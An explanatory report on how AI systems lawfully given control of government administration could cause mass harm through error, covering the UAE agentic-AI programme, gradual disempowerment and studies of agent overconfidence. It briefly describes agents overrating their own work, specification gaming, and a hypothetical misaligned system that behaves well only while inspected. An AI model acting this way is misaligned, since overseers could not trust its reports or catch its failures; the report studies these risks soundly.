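# Catastrophe through incompetent AI administration

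## What the risk is and how it differs from misaligned goals

Catastrophe through incompetent AI administration is the possibility that AI systems with lawful control over economic planning, infrastructure or public policy cause mass harm because they do the job worse than anyone supposes. The systems pursue the goals their owners gave them and nobody seizes power, but their mistakes reach very many people before anyone stops them. No AI administration has yet caused a catastrophe. The evidence for taking the risk seriously is indirect and comes from measurements of AI systems, simulated economies, famines with administrative causes, automated benefit systems and infrastructure failures. Applying any of it to an AI system that runs a ministry requires inference.

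Suppose a ministry of agriculture gives an AI system legal authority over grain. The system forecasts the harvest, sets the amount the state takes from each district (the procurement quota) and decides how much to import. Its goal is to feed everyone. This year it forecasts 10 million tonnes, with a 2 percent chance of a harvest below 9 million. It sets quotas at 30 percent of the forecast, or 3 million tonnes, and cancels the import contracts as unnecessary. The harvest is only 7 million tonnes. The state's 3 million is now 43 percent of the crop, and the countryside keeps 4 million tonnes instead of the planned 7 million. By the time hunger shows up in the ministry's figures, the grain is in the cities and new imports are two months away. These numbers are invented, but in the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 the state also based quotas on overestimated harvests and left the countryside with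 too little grain.

### Terms

The grain system is an AI agent (also called "agentic AI"), meaning an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, contrast such a system with one that answers a question and stops. They also distinguish how much freedom an operator grants a system from how reliably the system uses it, since a system can have broad permissions and still perform poorly on long tasks. The risk of incompetent administration arises when a system has more freedom than it can use reliably.

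A principal is the person or body on whose behalf a decision-maker acts, here the ministry. Legitimate delegation is a handover of decision-making power by those legally entitled to give it, without deception or seizure. The United Arab Emirates has already announced a programme of this kind. Legitimacy matters because safeguards against an AI takeover are designed to detect power that a system acquires without permission, so they would not detect a lawful handover.

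An AI system is incompetent when it fails to achieve the goal it was given and is actually pursuing. Competence depends on the task. A system could forecast harvests better than every ministry official and still be incompetent to set grain quotas from its forecasts alone. A misaligned system pursues a goal other than the one its principals intended. In misuse, the fault lies with a person. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user deliberately instructing an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. An official who told a system that sets grain quotas to starve a rebellious province would be misusing it.

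Definitions of an AI catastrophe vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, or some 800 million people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order, as examples. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about harms that include more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. This report uses that last threshold because it best suits failures of administration, which can ruin one country and leave others unharmed. The threshold's two criteria are far from equivalent, since a long blackout could cost $100 billion and kill few people, and Saeri and colleagues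 warn that they may not match. The Malawi famine of 2002 and the automated benefit scandals meet neither criterion, so they help explain how such failures work but provide little evidence of how large they can get.

### Telling incompetence from misalignment

Incompetence differs from misalignment in that the outcome is a failure even by the goal the system was actually pursuing. The grain system was incompetent because its goal was to feed everyone, and people went hungry. A system whose goal was the largest possible state purchase would be misaligned if it produced the same full depots and empty villages, because it would have achieved its goal.

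An incompetent system and a misaligned one look alike from outside. An inspector could supply the true harvest figure and see whether the system cuts the quotas. A system trying to feed everyone should cut them, while one pursuing tonnage has no reason to. The test isn't conclusive, because an overconfident system may dismiss the new figure as noise, and a misaligned system that plans ahead may cut quotas while the inspector is watching.

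The awkward case is a badly specified target. The ministry might want people fed but write "maximise tonnes purchased" into the system's instructions, on the theory that grain in state hands reaches the hungry. In Sienicki and Sienicki's formal definition, every possible policy has two scores, one by the written criterion and one by the human objective behind it. The specification is defective if at least one policy that maximises the written score is unacceptable by the intended standard. Reassuringly, they also prove that if the two scores never differ by more than ε for any available policy, a system that maximises the written score falls at most 2ε short of the best available intended score. In the worst case, the written score is ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best one.

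The reassurance depends on the words "any available policy". A ministry can compare scores only for policies that somebody has tried. Tonnage and nutrition may well rise together at modest quotas, but an optimiser will try quotas that no official ever set, and at those quotas the two can diverge.

In the tonnage case, the system did what its target asked, which by the test makes its conduct misaligned. Shah and colleagues agree, listing flawed specifications, under the name "specification gaming", as one of two sources of misalignment. The incompetence was the ministry's, because it failed at its own goal when it wrote the instruction. By contrast, a system that does pursue food for everyone but judges how well people are eating by depot stocks is itself incompetent. It is relying on a bad measurement, and the resulting hunger is its own failure. The written target does not settle which case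 one is looking at because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, training a system on a reward does not establish that it maximises that reward in use.

Authors define misalignment differently, and some definitions include incompetence. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish "harms from incompetence" from "harms from misdirected competence", which is close to the distinction drawn here. But they also find that one common use of "alignment" covers plain reliability, so that any system that produces less than the most competent output counts as misaligned. On that usage, the grain forecaster is misaligned by definition and the distinction disappears. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's much narrower definition, quoted in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), counts behaviour as misaligned only if it is unintended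 and arises "specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". That definition excludes the forecaster's honest misjudgement of the harvest.

Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm the developer didn't intend, and say it has made a mistake if it didn't know its outputs would cause such harm. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They define knowledge very broadly, to include any factor in the system or its training process that could in principle predict the harm. They call such a factor an intrinsic reason. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings the system was never told about, as when an AI jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral.

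Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the classification of a bad grain forecast depends on its cause. If a drought went unreported, the forecast is a mistake. If the system learned from years of inflated harvest reports, the cause is faulty training data, which they count as an intrinsic reason, so the same forecast could be misalignment even though the system's goal is the same. The goal test treats both cases as incompetence, so some of what they call misalignment falls within the subject of this report. Their category of "mistakes" is also too narrow for administration, because it covers only short sequences of outputs that directly cause harm, and a season of quotas is a long sequence.

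The distinction between incompetence and misaligned goals is easy to confuse with the one between erratic and systematic error. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure what share of a model's error comes from random variation between runs rather than consistent bias. Larger models were more erratic in several of their settings, and they suggest that future AIs may occasionally cause "industrial accidents" but be less likely to pursue wrong goals consistently. Erratic error is one form of incompetence, but consistent error can be another. For example, a forecaster that overestimates every harvest by a fifth may still have the right goal.

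### How a mistake becomes a catastrophe

Administrators make mistakes every day, but most of these mistakes hurt few people. Five conditions must all hold before a mistake can cause around a million deaths.

1. Authority. The system's decision takes effect without anyone deciding the matter afresh. A ministry can ignore a bad forecast from an adviser.
2. Error. The decision is wrong by the goal's own standard, and nothing marks it as doubtful. A system with good calibration, whose 2 percent chances come true 2 percent of the time, would seldom have been so sure of the harvest.
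3. Multiplication. The mistake reaches many people at once, because one model sets the quota in every district (a shared error) or because one failure sets off others.
4. Concealment or delay. False reports, slow statistics or plain trust in the system keep the principals from seeing the problem or from acting on it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and any of these steps can stall. A ministry that has dismissed its grain officers may also find that it cannot afford to switch the system off.
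5. No reserve. A reserve is stock, spare capacity or money held back to absorb a mistake or a shock. With 3 million tonnes in store and lorries to move it, the ministry in the example would have faced an expensive embarrassment.

Removing one condition will often reduce the disaster to an ordinary failure. But one condition can help cause another. In the example, the confident forecast was the reason for cancelling the imports, so the error contributed to the lack of a reserve. Multiplying separate probability estimates for the five conditions would therefore probably understate the danger. Proving one condition also doesn't prove the rest. An experiment showing that AI forecasters are overconfident doesn't establish whether a government would act on their forecasts, or how long it would take to notice any errors.

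Three of the quantities involved fit into a simple formula:

wrong decisions = decisions per day × error rate × days to correction

The last term is the time to correction, which runs from the first wrong decision until the wrong decisions stop. An office of officials that makes 500 purchasing decisions a day and gets 4 percent of them wrong will make 600 wrong decisions in 30 days. An AI system that makes 20,000 decisions a day and gets only 1 percent wrong will make 6,000 in the same period, ten times as many, even though its error rate is a quarter of the officials'. If somebody catches the fault after three days instead of thirty, the total drops to 600. If the system made only 500 decisions a day, it would make 150 wrong decisions in 30 days. Greater accuracy still reduces mistakes when volume and delay stay the same, but increases in either can cancel that benefit.

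The formula leaves out a good deal. It counts a national harvest forecast as one decision, however many people would starve if it were wrong. Harm can also grow faster than the number of errors, because the first villages to run short can borrow from their neighbours or draw on the district store, while later ones find that neither has grain left. An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes cluster. A rate of 1 percent could mean that decisions are wrong in one district in a hundred every day, or in every district on one day in a hundred. Finally, stopping the decisions does not undo the harm, since a family that has eaten its seed grain is still ruined after the quota is corrected.

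### Where published classifications put the risk

Most of the literature on catastrophic AI risk is about systems that are too good at something, and it usually gives less attention to honest error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical treatment of badly specified goals, attributes the danger it describes to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence".

Shah and colleagues name this risk as one of four areas, beside misuse, misalignment and structural risks, but leave it out of scope because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle it. Where there is no adversary, they argue, practices such as testing work well, and should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They say these practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they allow that this is partly because only very large harms count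 as severe. The argument is persuasive for a component that engineers can test until it breaks, but weaker for a ministry, which cannot run a harvest twice. The history of famine also casts doubt on the idea that human administrative error rarely does severe harm. One of the four remedies that Shah and colleagues recommend is to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, which a government can no longer do once it has delegated its food supply to AI.

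Grey and Segerie sort the causes of AI risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and treat accidents only as something that makes those three worse. Chin's framework has room for incompetent administration because it describes each risk along seven dimensions, including intent (deliberate or not) and competency, where incompetence means that a model fails at something people want. The grain case is unintentional and incompetent. Chin covers six catastrophic risks, from biological weapons to geopolitical conflict, but labels none of them "incompetent"; each is "competent" or "variable". Chin picked risks that people already discuss, so the gap reflects where researchers have looked and doesn't show that incompetent AI is safe.

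Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis, published in October 2026, comes closer. In the chapter on accidental catastrophe, they distinguish poor execution of the right task from successful optimisation of a bad criterion, and they note that a system can pursue the intended task and still fail when conditions change. Their risk model has terms for misalignment, misuse, organisational vulnerability, competitive pressure and weak safeguards, but none for honest error. It can account for a well-meant blunder only through the terms for organisational vulnerability and weak safeguards. They caution, however, that leaving a variable out does not show it to be irrelevant.

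The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues lists this risk separately, as "lack of capability or robustness", among 24 risks. It was not among the five most severe, but the panel gave each of the 24 at least a 5 percent chance of becoming catastrophic by 2030, even if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions. One panellist thought catastrophe possible if fragile AI components underpin critical national infrastructure or defence "without fallback mechanisms", which is the condition of no reserve. These figures are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues say they are not calibrated frequencies. The category is also broader than government by AI because it includes every unreliable system, from a bank's fraud filter to a diagnostic tool, so the share of that probability that belongs to lawful administration is unknown.

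## How governments and operators hand authority to AI

A government can gradually give an AI system a larger part in a decision. Five steps cover most of the range, and they differ mainly in what happens if the responsible official does nothing.

| Step | In the grain ministry | If the official does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The system forecasts the harvest and an official works out the quota | There is no quota |
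| Default recommendation | The system fills in a quota and an official signs or changes it | There is no quota |
| Decision with a human veto | The quota takes effect after two days unless an official objects | The system's quota stands |
| Decision with later audit | The quota takes effect at once and auditors check some districts afterwards | The system's quota stands until an audit finds a fault |
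| Decision alone | The quota takes effect and nobody checks it | The system's quota stands |

The biggest change comes with the veto, because from that point on the system's decision takes effect if nobody acts. Under the rules, this is the first point at which a decision can take effect without a person deciding the case afresh, but in practice that can happen earlier. An official who must sign 400 pre-filled decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and will probably decide few of them afresh. Where a case belongs on the scale therefore depends on workload and staffing as well as the rules.

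In some recent cases, AI clearly has an advisory role. In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) introduced an AI adviser to its cabinet. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) presents it as a way to make decisions faster and more accurately. Later that month Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting using an agentic AI platform. According to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026), AI tools shaped the discussion of public programmes, which the crown prince then approved.

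Other cases are hard to classify. The state oil company ADNOC has more than 115 AI agents working in functions such as finance, procurement and auditing, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, but we can't tell from that number what any agent may do without approval.

### The UAE programme

The UAE's plan for its federal government is much higher on the scale, at least in its wording. On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of federal sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The Dubai Media Office's official text, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, calls for redesigning policies, processes and procedures around what AI can do. The stated aims are lower operating costs, higher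 productivity and faster services. A taskforce under the minister of cabinet affairs runs the project, and ministries are to join in phases as assessments of performance and impact come in. The text gives no method for counting half of a government's operations. Half of all transactions could be routine renewals, which would give AI far less power than half of all policy decisions.

The government will also score its own leaders on the change. The prime minister, quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, lists the measures as "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI". The quality measure gives ministers some reason to be careful. But a minister who holds back a system because it might fail in a rare drought immediately scores lower on speed, and may never get credit for preventing a disaster. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired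 by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that in May the cabinet put each minister or agency head in charge of a team to carry out the change. These teams also set the targets and indicators for evaluating it, so the people under pressure to adopt AI help decide how its adoption is judged.

By late 2026, most of the government's uses of AI either gave it little authority or were still only planned. In May the government launched four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. According to the official description, the procurement agent supports procurement teams and the customer service agent finds information for staff. The tax agent is supposed to improve data verification and reviews, but the description doesn't specify who decides that a taxpayer owes more.

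Each federal body then had 90 days to complete what Middle East AI News' *UAE launches 90-day agentic AI sprint across 50 federal entities* calls a full service launch. But the last of the three phases consists of defining requirements and drafting initial execution plans. The ten priority areas are mostly office functions, such as human resources and procurement, but they also include internal audit, one of the ways a ministry would expect to find its own mistakes.

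The UAE programme's track for strategy, foresight and policy, the part closest to running a country, began in August. There is little evidence for it so far. ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) describes a workshop for more than 100 officials and quotes the principle "Human leads, AI enables".

In late November the cabinet approved a general strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and run agents. Gokulan (2026) reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that the strategy's targets are to cut the time needed to complete operations and develop strategies by at least half, and to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's outputs by 90 percent. Gokulan gives no baseline for the accuracy target, which presumably means fewer errors, since accuracy of 60 percent can't rise by 90 percent. The article also doesn't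 say what share of operations has already been converted. Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, adds that an "Agent Control Tower" will oversee the agents, with AI systems and human reviewers auditing it continuously. That arrangement would fit decisions with later audit, but it is still a plan and has no results yet.

On 8 December, the UAE cabinet clarified the legal position by issuing a decree-law on AI in federal bodies. According to *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026), these bodies may now use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions without an amendment to each separate statute. AI may analyse and recommend but may not exercise discretionary powers, and its use does not count as a transfer or delegation of a body's powers. People must be told of any substantive part AI played in preparing a decision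 with legal consequences for them.

The law is much more cautious than the April announcement. Where an official has discretion, the law seems to let AI go no further than the default recommendation. It could give AI more authority over decisions that follow fixed rules, depending on how the cabinet fills in the details. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) says the law requires human review of AI-generated decisions, while Al Amir describes oversight proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy. Proportionate oversight could mean checking every case or only an occasional sample.

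On paper, then, the UAE has not delegated any statutory power to AI. Whether it has in practice will depend on how often officials change what the systems propose, and the announcements contain no figures on that.

### Why governments delegate

The UAE gives cost and speed as its reasons for handing authority to AI, and early results can look good. Its finance ministry added generative AI to its call centre and then beat all its service targets for the first half of 2026. The ministry's *Ministry of Finance integrates generative AI into call centre* reports that 97 percent of enquiries were resolved at first contact, against a target of 90 percent. These are the ministry's own figures, and they measure service, so an enquiry might well count as resolved even if the caller received a confident wrong answer.

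Governments also hand authority to AI because caseloads are rising, and AI is probably causing some of the rise. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a public service. It counts ordinary chatbots with tools such as web search as agents. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters submitted ran to more than 4,000 pages.

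Schmitz and colleagues looked for such surges in 2,288 candidate services across 12 countries. They kept a case only if AI could plausibly have made requests easier to prepare, demand had changed in a matching way, and officials or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI. That left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. In 87 percent of them, the mechanism was easily produced, legally sophisticated text, which people then submitted by hand. The study can't establish how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before the release of ChatGPT. It may also miss surges that nobody has publicly attributed to AI.

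Suppose a court can clear 1,000 cases a month and receives 1,000. If filings rise by 55 percent, it falls behind by 550 cases a month, and after a year the backlog is 6,600 cases, more than six months' work. The court could charge fees, which Schmitz and colleagues find quick and effective, but fees deter poor claimants, and many countries forbid them for welfare applications. Hiring staff costs money, and redesigning a service can take years. Using AI to process cases is attractive because its capacity can grow with the number of filings.

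Governments introduced AI tools in response to flooding in 21 of the 84 cases. Brazil used them to better detect AI-generated medical certificates in disability claims, and British officials used them to analyse large numbers of comments on local plans. Almost all the tools handled only one step of a process. Schmitz and colleagues also see no severe operational risk from flooding, because fees and similar obstacles have contained earlier surges. Their study is good evidence that caseloads push agencies to adopt AI, but much weaker evidence that caseloads push them to hand decisions to AI, which would require agencies to keep moving up the scale as the pressure continued.

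Officials expect some movement toward giving AI more authority. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a shift from tools that support decisions to systems that act. The group's members, officials from several countries, agree that AI capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

### Why authority is hard to take back

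A cabinet can revoke an AI system's permissions in an afternoon. Getting the work done without the system is harder, for several reasons.

Governments that hand work to AI can lose the staff and skills needed to do it themselves. If a ministry has let its grain officers go, nobody is left who knows which district chiefs exaggerate or how to estimate a crop from the road. Reviewers who stay can lose their skills too. The UAE plans to train 80,000 federal employees to use agentic AI, which is sensible preparation for working with the systems but will help little if employees have to do the work themselves.

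Handing work to AI is also hard to reverse because the work changes. Once an agency has rebuilt its forms, databases and deadlines around an AI system, as the UAE order requires, it has no old procedure to return to. Caseloads make returning even harder. If the court in the example took on AI to handle 1,550 filings a month and then switched it off, it would still receive 1,550 but have staff for only 1,000. Schmitz and colleagues also warn that careless adoption can tie a government to one supplier.

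Competition also makes it harder for a government to withdraw an AI system, since it may fear falling behind governments that keep theirs. At a government retreat in May, the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, warned that governments slow to adopt agentic AI risk a widening capability gap.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. A state depends on its citizens for taxes and on its officials and soldiers to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. If AI does the work and generates the revenue, the state depends less on people, and voting and protest lose force. The researchers argue that states will replace people anyway, because AI could give them an edge over rivals, cheaper administration and officials who don't take bribes or build a power base. Since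 companies, states and culture influence one another, a loss of human influence in one can spread to the others. The loss could be effectively irreversible, even if no AI system seeks power.

One part of the argument, called anticipatory disinvestment, is that people stop investing in a skill when they expect machines to take it over. A ministry that plans to automate grain quotas in two years has little reason to train grain officers today. If the system arrives late or performs badly, the ministry will be short of officers even though it never handed over any authority.

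*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and contains no measurements of governments that have adopted AI. Its closest historical support is the rentier state, which gets its money from oil or similar income and tends to be less accountable to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. The argument also assumes that AI is the more competitive choice, so it fits poorly as evidence for a risk that comes from incompetence. If an AI administrator were plainly worse than the officials it replaced, competition should drive it out.

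That objection works for failures that show up quickly. Suppose a grain system does well in ordinary years but has a 5 percent chance each year of failing badly. It has a 77 percent chance of getting through its first five years without a bad failure. If it does, it will have an excellent record, and the grain officers will have found other jobs. Competition would have rewarded the system's speed and low cost during that time, and the ministry would discover the weakness only after it had come to depend on the system.

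### Whether AI could make government easier to check

Nick Caputo, who works on AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful. Caputo expects bureaucracy to survive very capable AI and perhaps to grow with it, and argues that AI could improve how agencies perceive, reason, decide and remember. It could also make them "scrutable", meaning outsiders could follow how an agency reached a decision. Delegating to AI might then mean that mistakes are corrected sooner.

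The economist James Broughel objects in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that the reasoning an agency displays may not be the reasoning it used. Better tools don't change officials' incentives, so an agency could use AI to write more convincing justifications for decisions it had already made.

Broughel's main example is the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and must consider the public's comments. In a survey of 52 government offices, almost all reported that comments had led to substantive changes in final rules. Writing a good comment used to take expertise and money, so a detailed one suggested that its sender had something at stake and something worth saying. AI lets anyone write a comment that looks expert. If officials can't tell which comments are informed, they may discount them all, and people with real knowledge will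 stop writing. An agency could then know less about what its rules do, even with more analysis on file. Fabricated comments were a problem even before generative AI, making up nearly 18 million of the 22 million submitted on a 2017 internet regulation.

In a note published with the reply, Caputo concedes that incentives matter and that legal reform is probably necessary, but argues that Congress, the courts and the public could use advanced AI to examine agencies directly. Officials would then have a reason to keep honest records, because somebody could check them.

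Broughel's objection is strongest where an agency's motives are in doubt and has less force against honest error, because an outsider can compare a forecast of 10 million tonnes with the actual harvest, whatever reasons the ministry gave for the forecast. But the outsider needs the forecast, an independent measure of the harvest, and enough standing to make the ministry listen. The UAE's decree-law preserves individuals' right to object to decisions and ask for reviews. That right helps someone whose licence application fails, but it is poorly suited to challenging a national forecast.

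## How AI systems err: overconfidence, inconsistency and shared mistakes

Two AI systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. If a system's confidence drops when its forecast is unreliable, the ministry can keep its import contracts in case the forecast is wrong. If its mistakes vary between runs, running it again will often expose them, but a consistent mistake will recur. Districts with a bad quota can get grain from the others, unless every district has the same bad quota.

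Researchers have measured these properties mainly on programming tasks, exam questions and forecasts, and not yet in government.

### How to measure confidence

Overconfidence is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate. If an agent predicts an 80 percent chance of success on each of 100 tasks and completes 50 of them, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

That average can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose an agent states 90 percent confidence on half its tasks and 50 percent on the other half, and succeeds at 70 percent of each. Its overconfidence is zero, although every estimate is 20 points off. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this problem. Researchers group the predictions by stated confidence, measure the size of the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups.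 This agent's ECE is 0.20.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. The agent that states 80 percent and succeeds half the time scores 0.34. If the true chance of success is p and the agent states c, its expected score is

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The second term is zero only when c equals p, so an agent can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. If the agent had stated 50 percent, it would have scored 0.25.

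An agent that estimates a 50 percent chance of success on every task and succeeds at half of them is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which tasks it will fail. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, is a separate skill. The usual measure (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

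### How overconfident agents are

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems. A typical solution changes about 100 lines across four files, and automatic tests decide whether it works. For each task, a separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began and again when it could read the finished patch. In a variant of the second estimate, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs first.

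| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before work began | Estimate on review | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimated chances of success were far too high overall, and overconfidence was much more common than underconfidence. Across all the models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed tasks were 70 percent or higher, while only 11 percent of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30 percent.

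Even when the models reviewed the finished work, they predicted success little better than by guessing. Their discrimination was between 0.51 and 0.58, slightly worse than before the work began. With 100 tasks, that drop could be chance, but one would expect models to do much better after seeing the work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and draws attention away from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent put the chance of success at 45 percent because it would be hard to find the exact name of a browser setting without a reference. The reviewing agent saw sensible-looking code and put the chance at 82 percent, but the patch failed.

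Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT lowered its estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more on patches that failed, which suggests that they found real problems, although the samples are too small to be sure. For GPT, a statistical correction called Platt scaling worked better than the instruction, reducing ECE to 0.01. It uses known outcomes to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into actual success rates.

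Rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it can't show which decisions are bad. It also requires a record of outcomes on similar tasks. A tax office could build one in weeks by having experienced staff decide a sample of cases independently. But a ministry that forecasts the national harvest once a year gets only one outcome a year, and a correction based on ordinary years may not hold in a drought.

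Part of the measured overconfidence may come from faulty tests, because an agent that solves a task correctly looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that calibration scores improved when they dropped the flawed tasks from a customer-service benchmark. But faulty tests would have to be very common to explain gaps of 34 to 55 points.

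### Results for newer models

The models in Kaddour and colleagues' study are about a year old, and results for newer ones are more mixed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as general assistants and as customer-service agents. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination generally improved in customer service, but it did not improve noticeably on the assistant tasks, and some of the latest models did worse. The confidence of those models may be a better guide to how often they fail, but not to which tasks they will fail.

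Some newer agents still rate their own work too highly. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then grade the result without seeing the official tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to overrate itself, sometimes giving grades in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10 points, but its average score of almost 97 percent left little room to overestimate. On one very hard program, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both recognised that the work had gone badly, yet gave themselves about 70 percent when the true scores were 7 and 14.5 percent. These were preliminary experiments on one kind of task, but that case is worrying because a government most needs an accurate warning when the failure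 is large.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that two small, cheaper models were more overconfident than a large one, GLM-5.2, on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 to 15 percentage points and the small models by 22 to 41. Every model gave lower estimates of its chance of success on the harder of two sets of tasks, but the estimates fell by less than its success rate did. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. An agency choosing between them by stated confidence would have had no reason to pay for the better model.

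A good result on one task is also weak evidence of how a system will do on another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a chart-reading quiz given to several models. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98 percent confidence on average and got 97 percent of the answers right. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89 percent and also getting 97 percent right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 98 percent and got 84 percent right. Sánchez then gave six models financial questions to answer from a folder of documents. They got 83 to 89 percent right when the folder held only relevant documents, and 68 to 81 percent when irrelevant ones were added. Sánchez also reports that models expressed the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, and warns that several of the study's conclusions depend on how strictly one grades the answers. A ministry's files are more like the cluttered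 folder, so a pilot project with tidy data could make a system look better calibrated than it will be in use.

### Whether confidence gives an early warning

An official supervising an agent would want its confidence to fall when a task starts to go wrong. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude's confidence fell during 97 percent of tasks and GPT's during 71 percent, but it fell about as much on successful tasks as on failed ones. By contrast, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they worked on a software repair task, giving a new estimate after every action. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better at telling success from failure as they worked.

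An agent's stated confidence can be much more informative at the end of a task than partway through. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on questions that take many web searches to answer. When an agent had finished, its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an average discrimination of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested averaged more than 0.60. One reason is that agents often abandon the line of search their earlier confidence referred to. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final estimate and starting again if it is low. That works for research, where a failed attempt wastes only time and money, but an agent that buys grain or issues benefit decisions has already affected people by the time it finishes.

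Training may help with this. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent in a simulated household, rewarding it for accurately estimating whether the whole task would succeed. ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. The agent mostly learned to recognise from the start which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Like rescaling, this method needs many completed tasks with known outcomes, and the household simulation can generate thousands.

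### What overconfidence costs

Overconfidence does harm when an agent, or the official in charge of it, uses the estimate to decide whether to act. Suppose a correct action gains 1 and a wrong one loses 2, while leaving the matter to a person gains and loses nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected result of acting is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 = 3p − 2

which is positive only if p is above 67 percent. An agent that puts its chance at 73 percent expects to gain 0.19 per action, so it goes ahead. If its true success rate is 35 percent, it loses 0.95 per action instead. Over 1,000 actions, it expects a gain of 190 and causes a loss of 950.

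A well-calibrated agent that was just as incompetent would put its chance of success at 35 percent and hand the work to a person, so the whole loss comes from the wrong estimate. Looking for bugs would also have helped here, because it lowers GPT's average estimate to 61 percent, below the threshold. But if a wrong action lost only 1, the threshold would be 50 percent, and an agent with that estimate would still act and lose an average of 0.30 each time.

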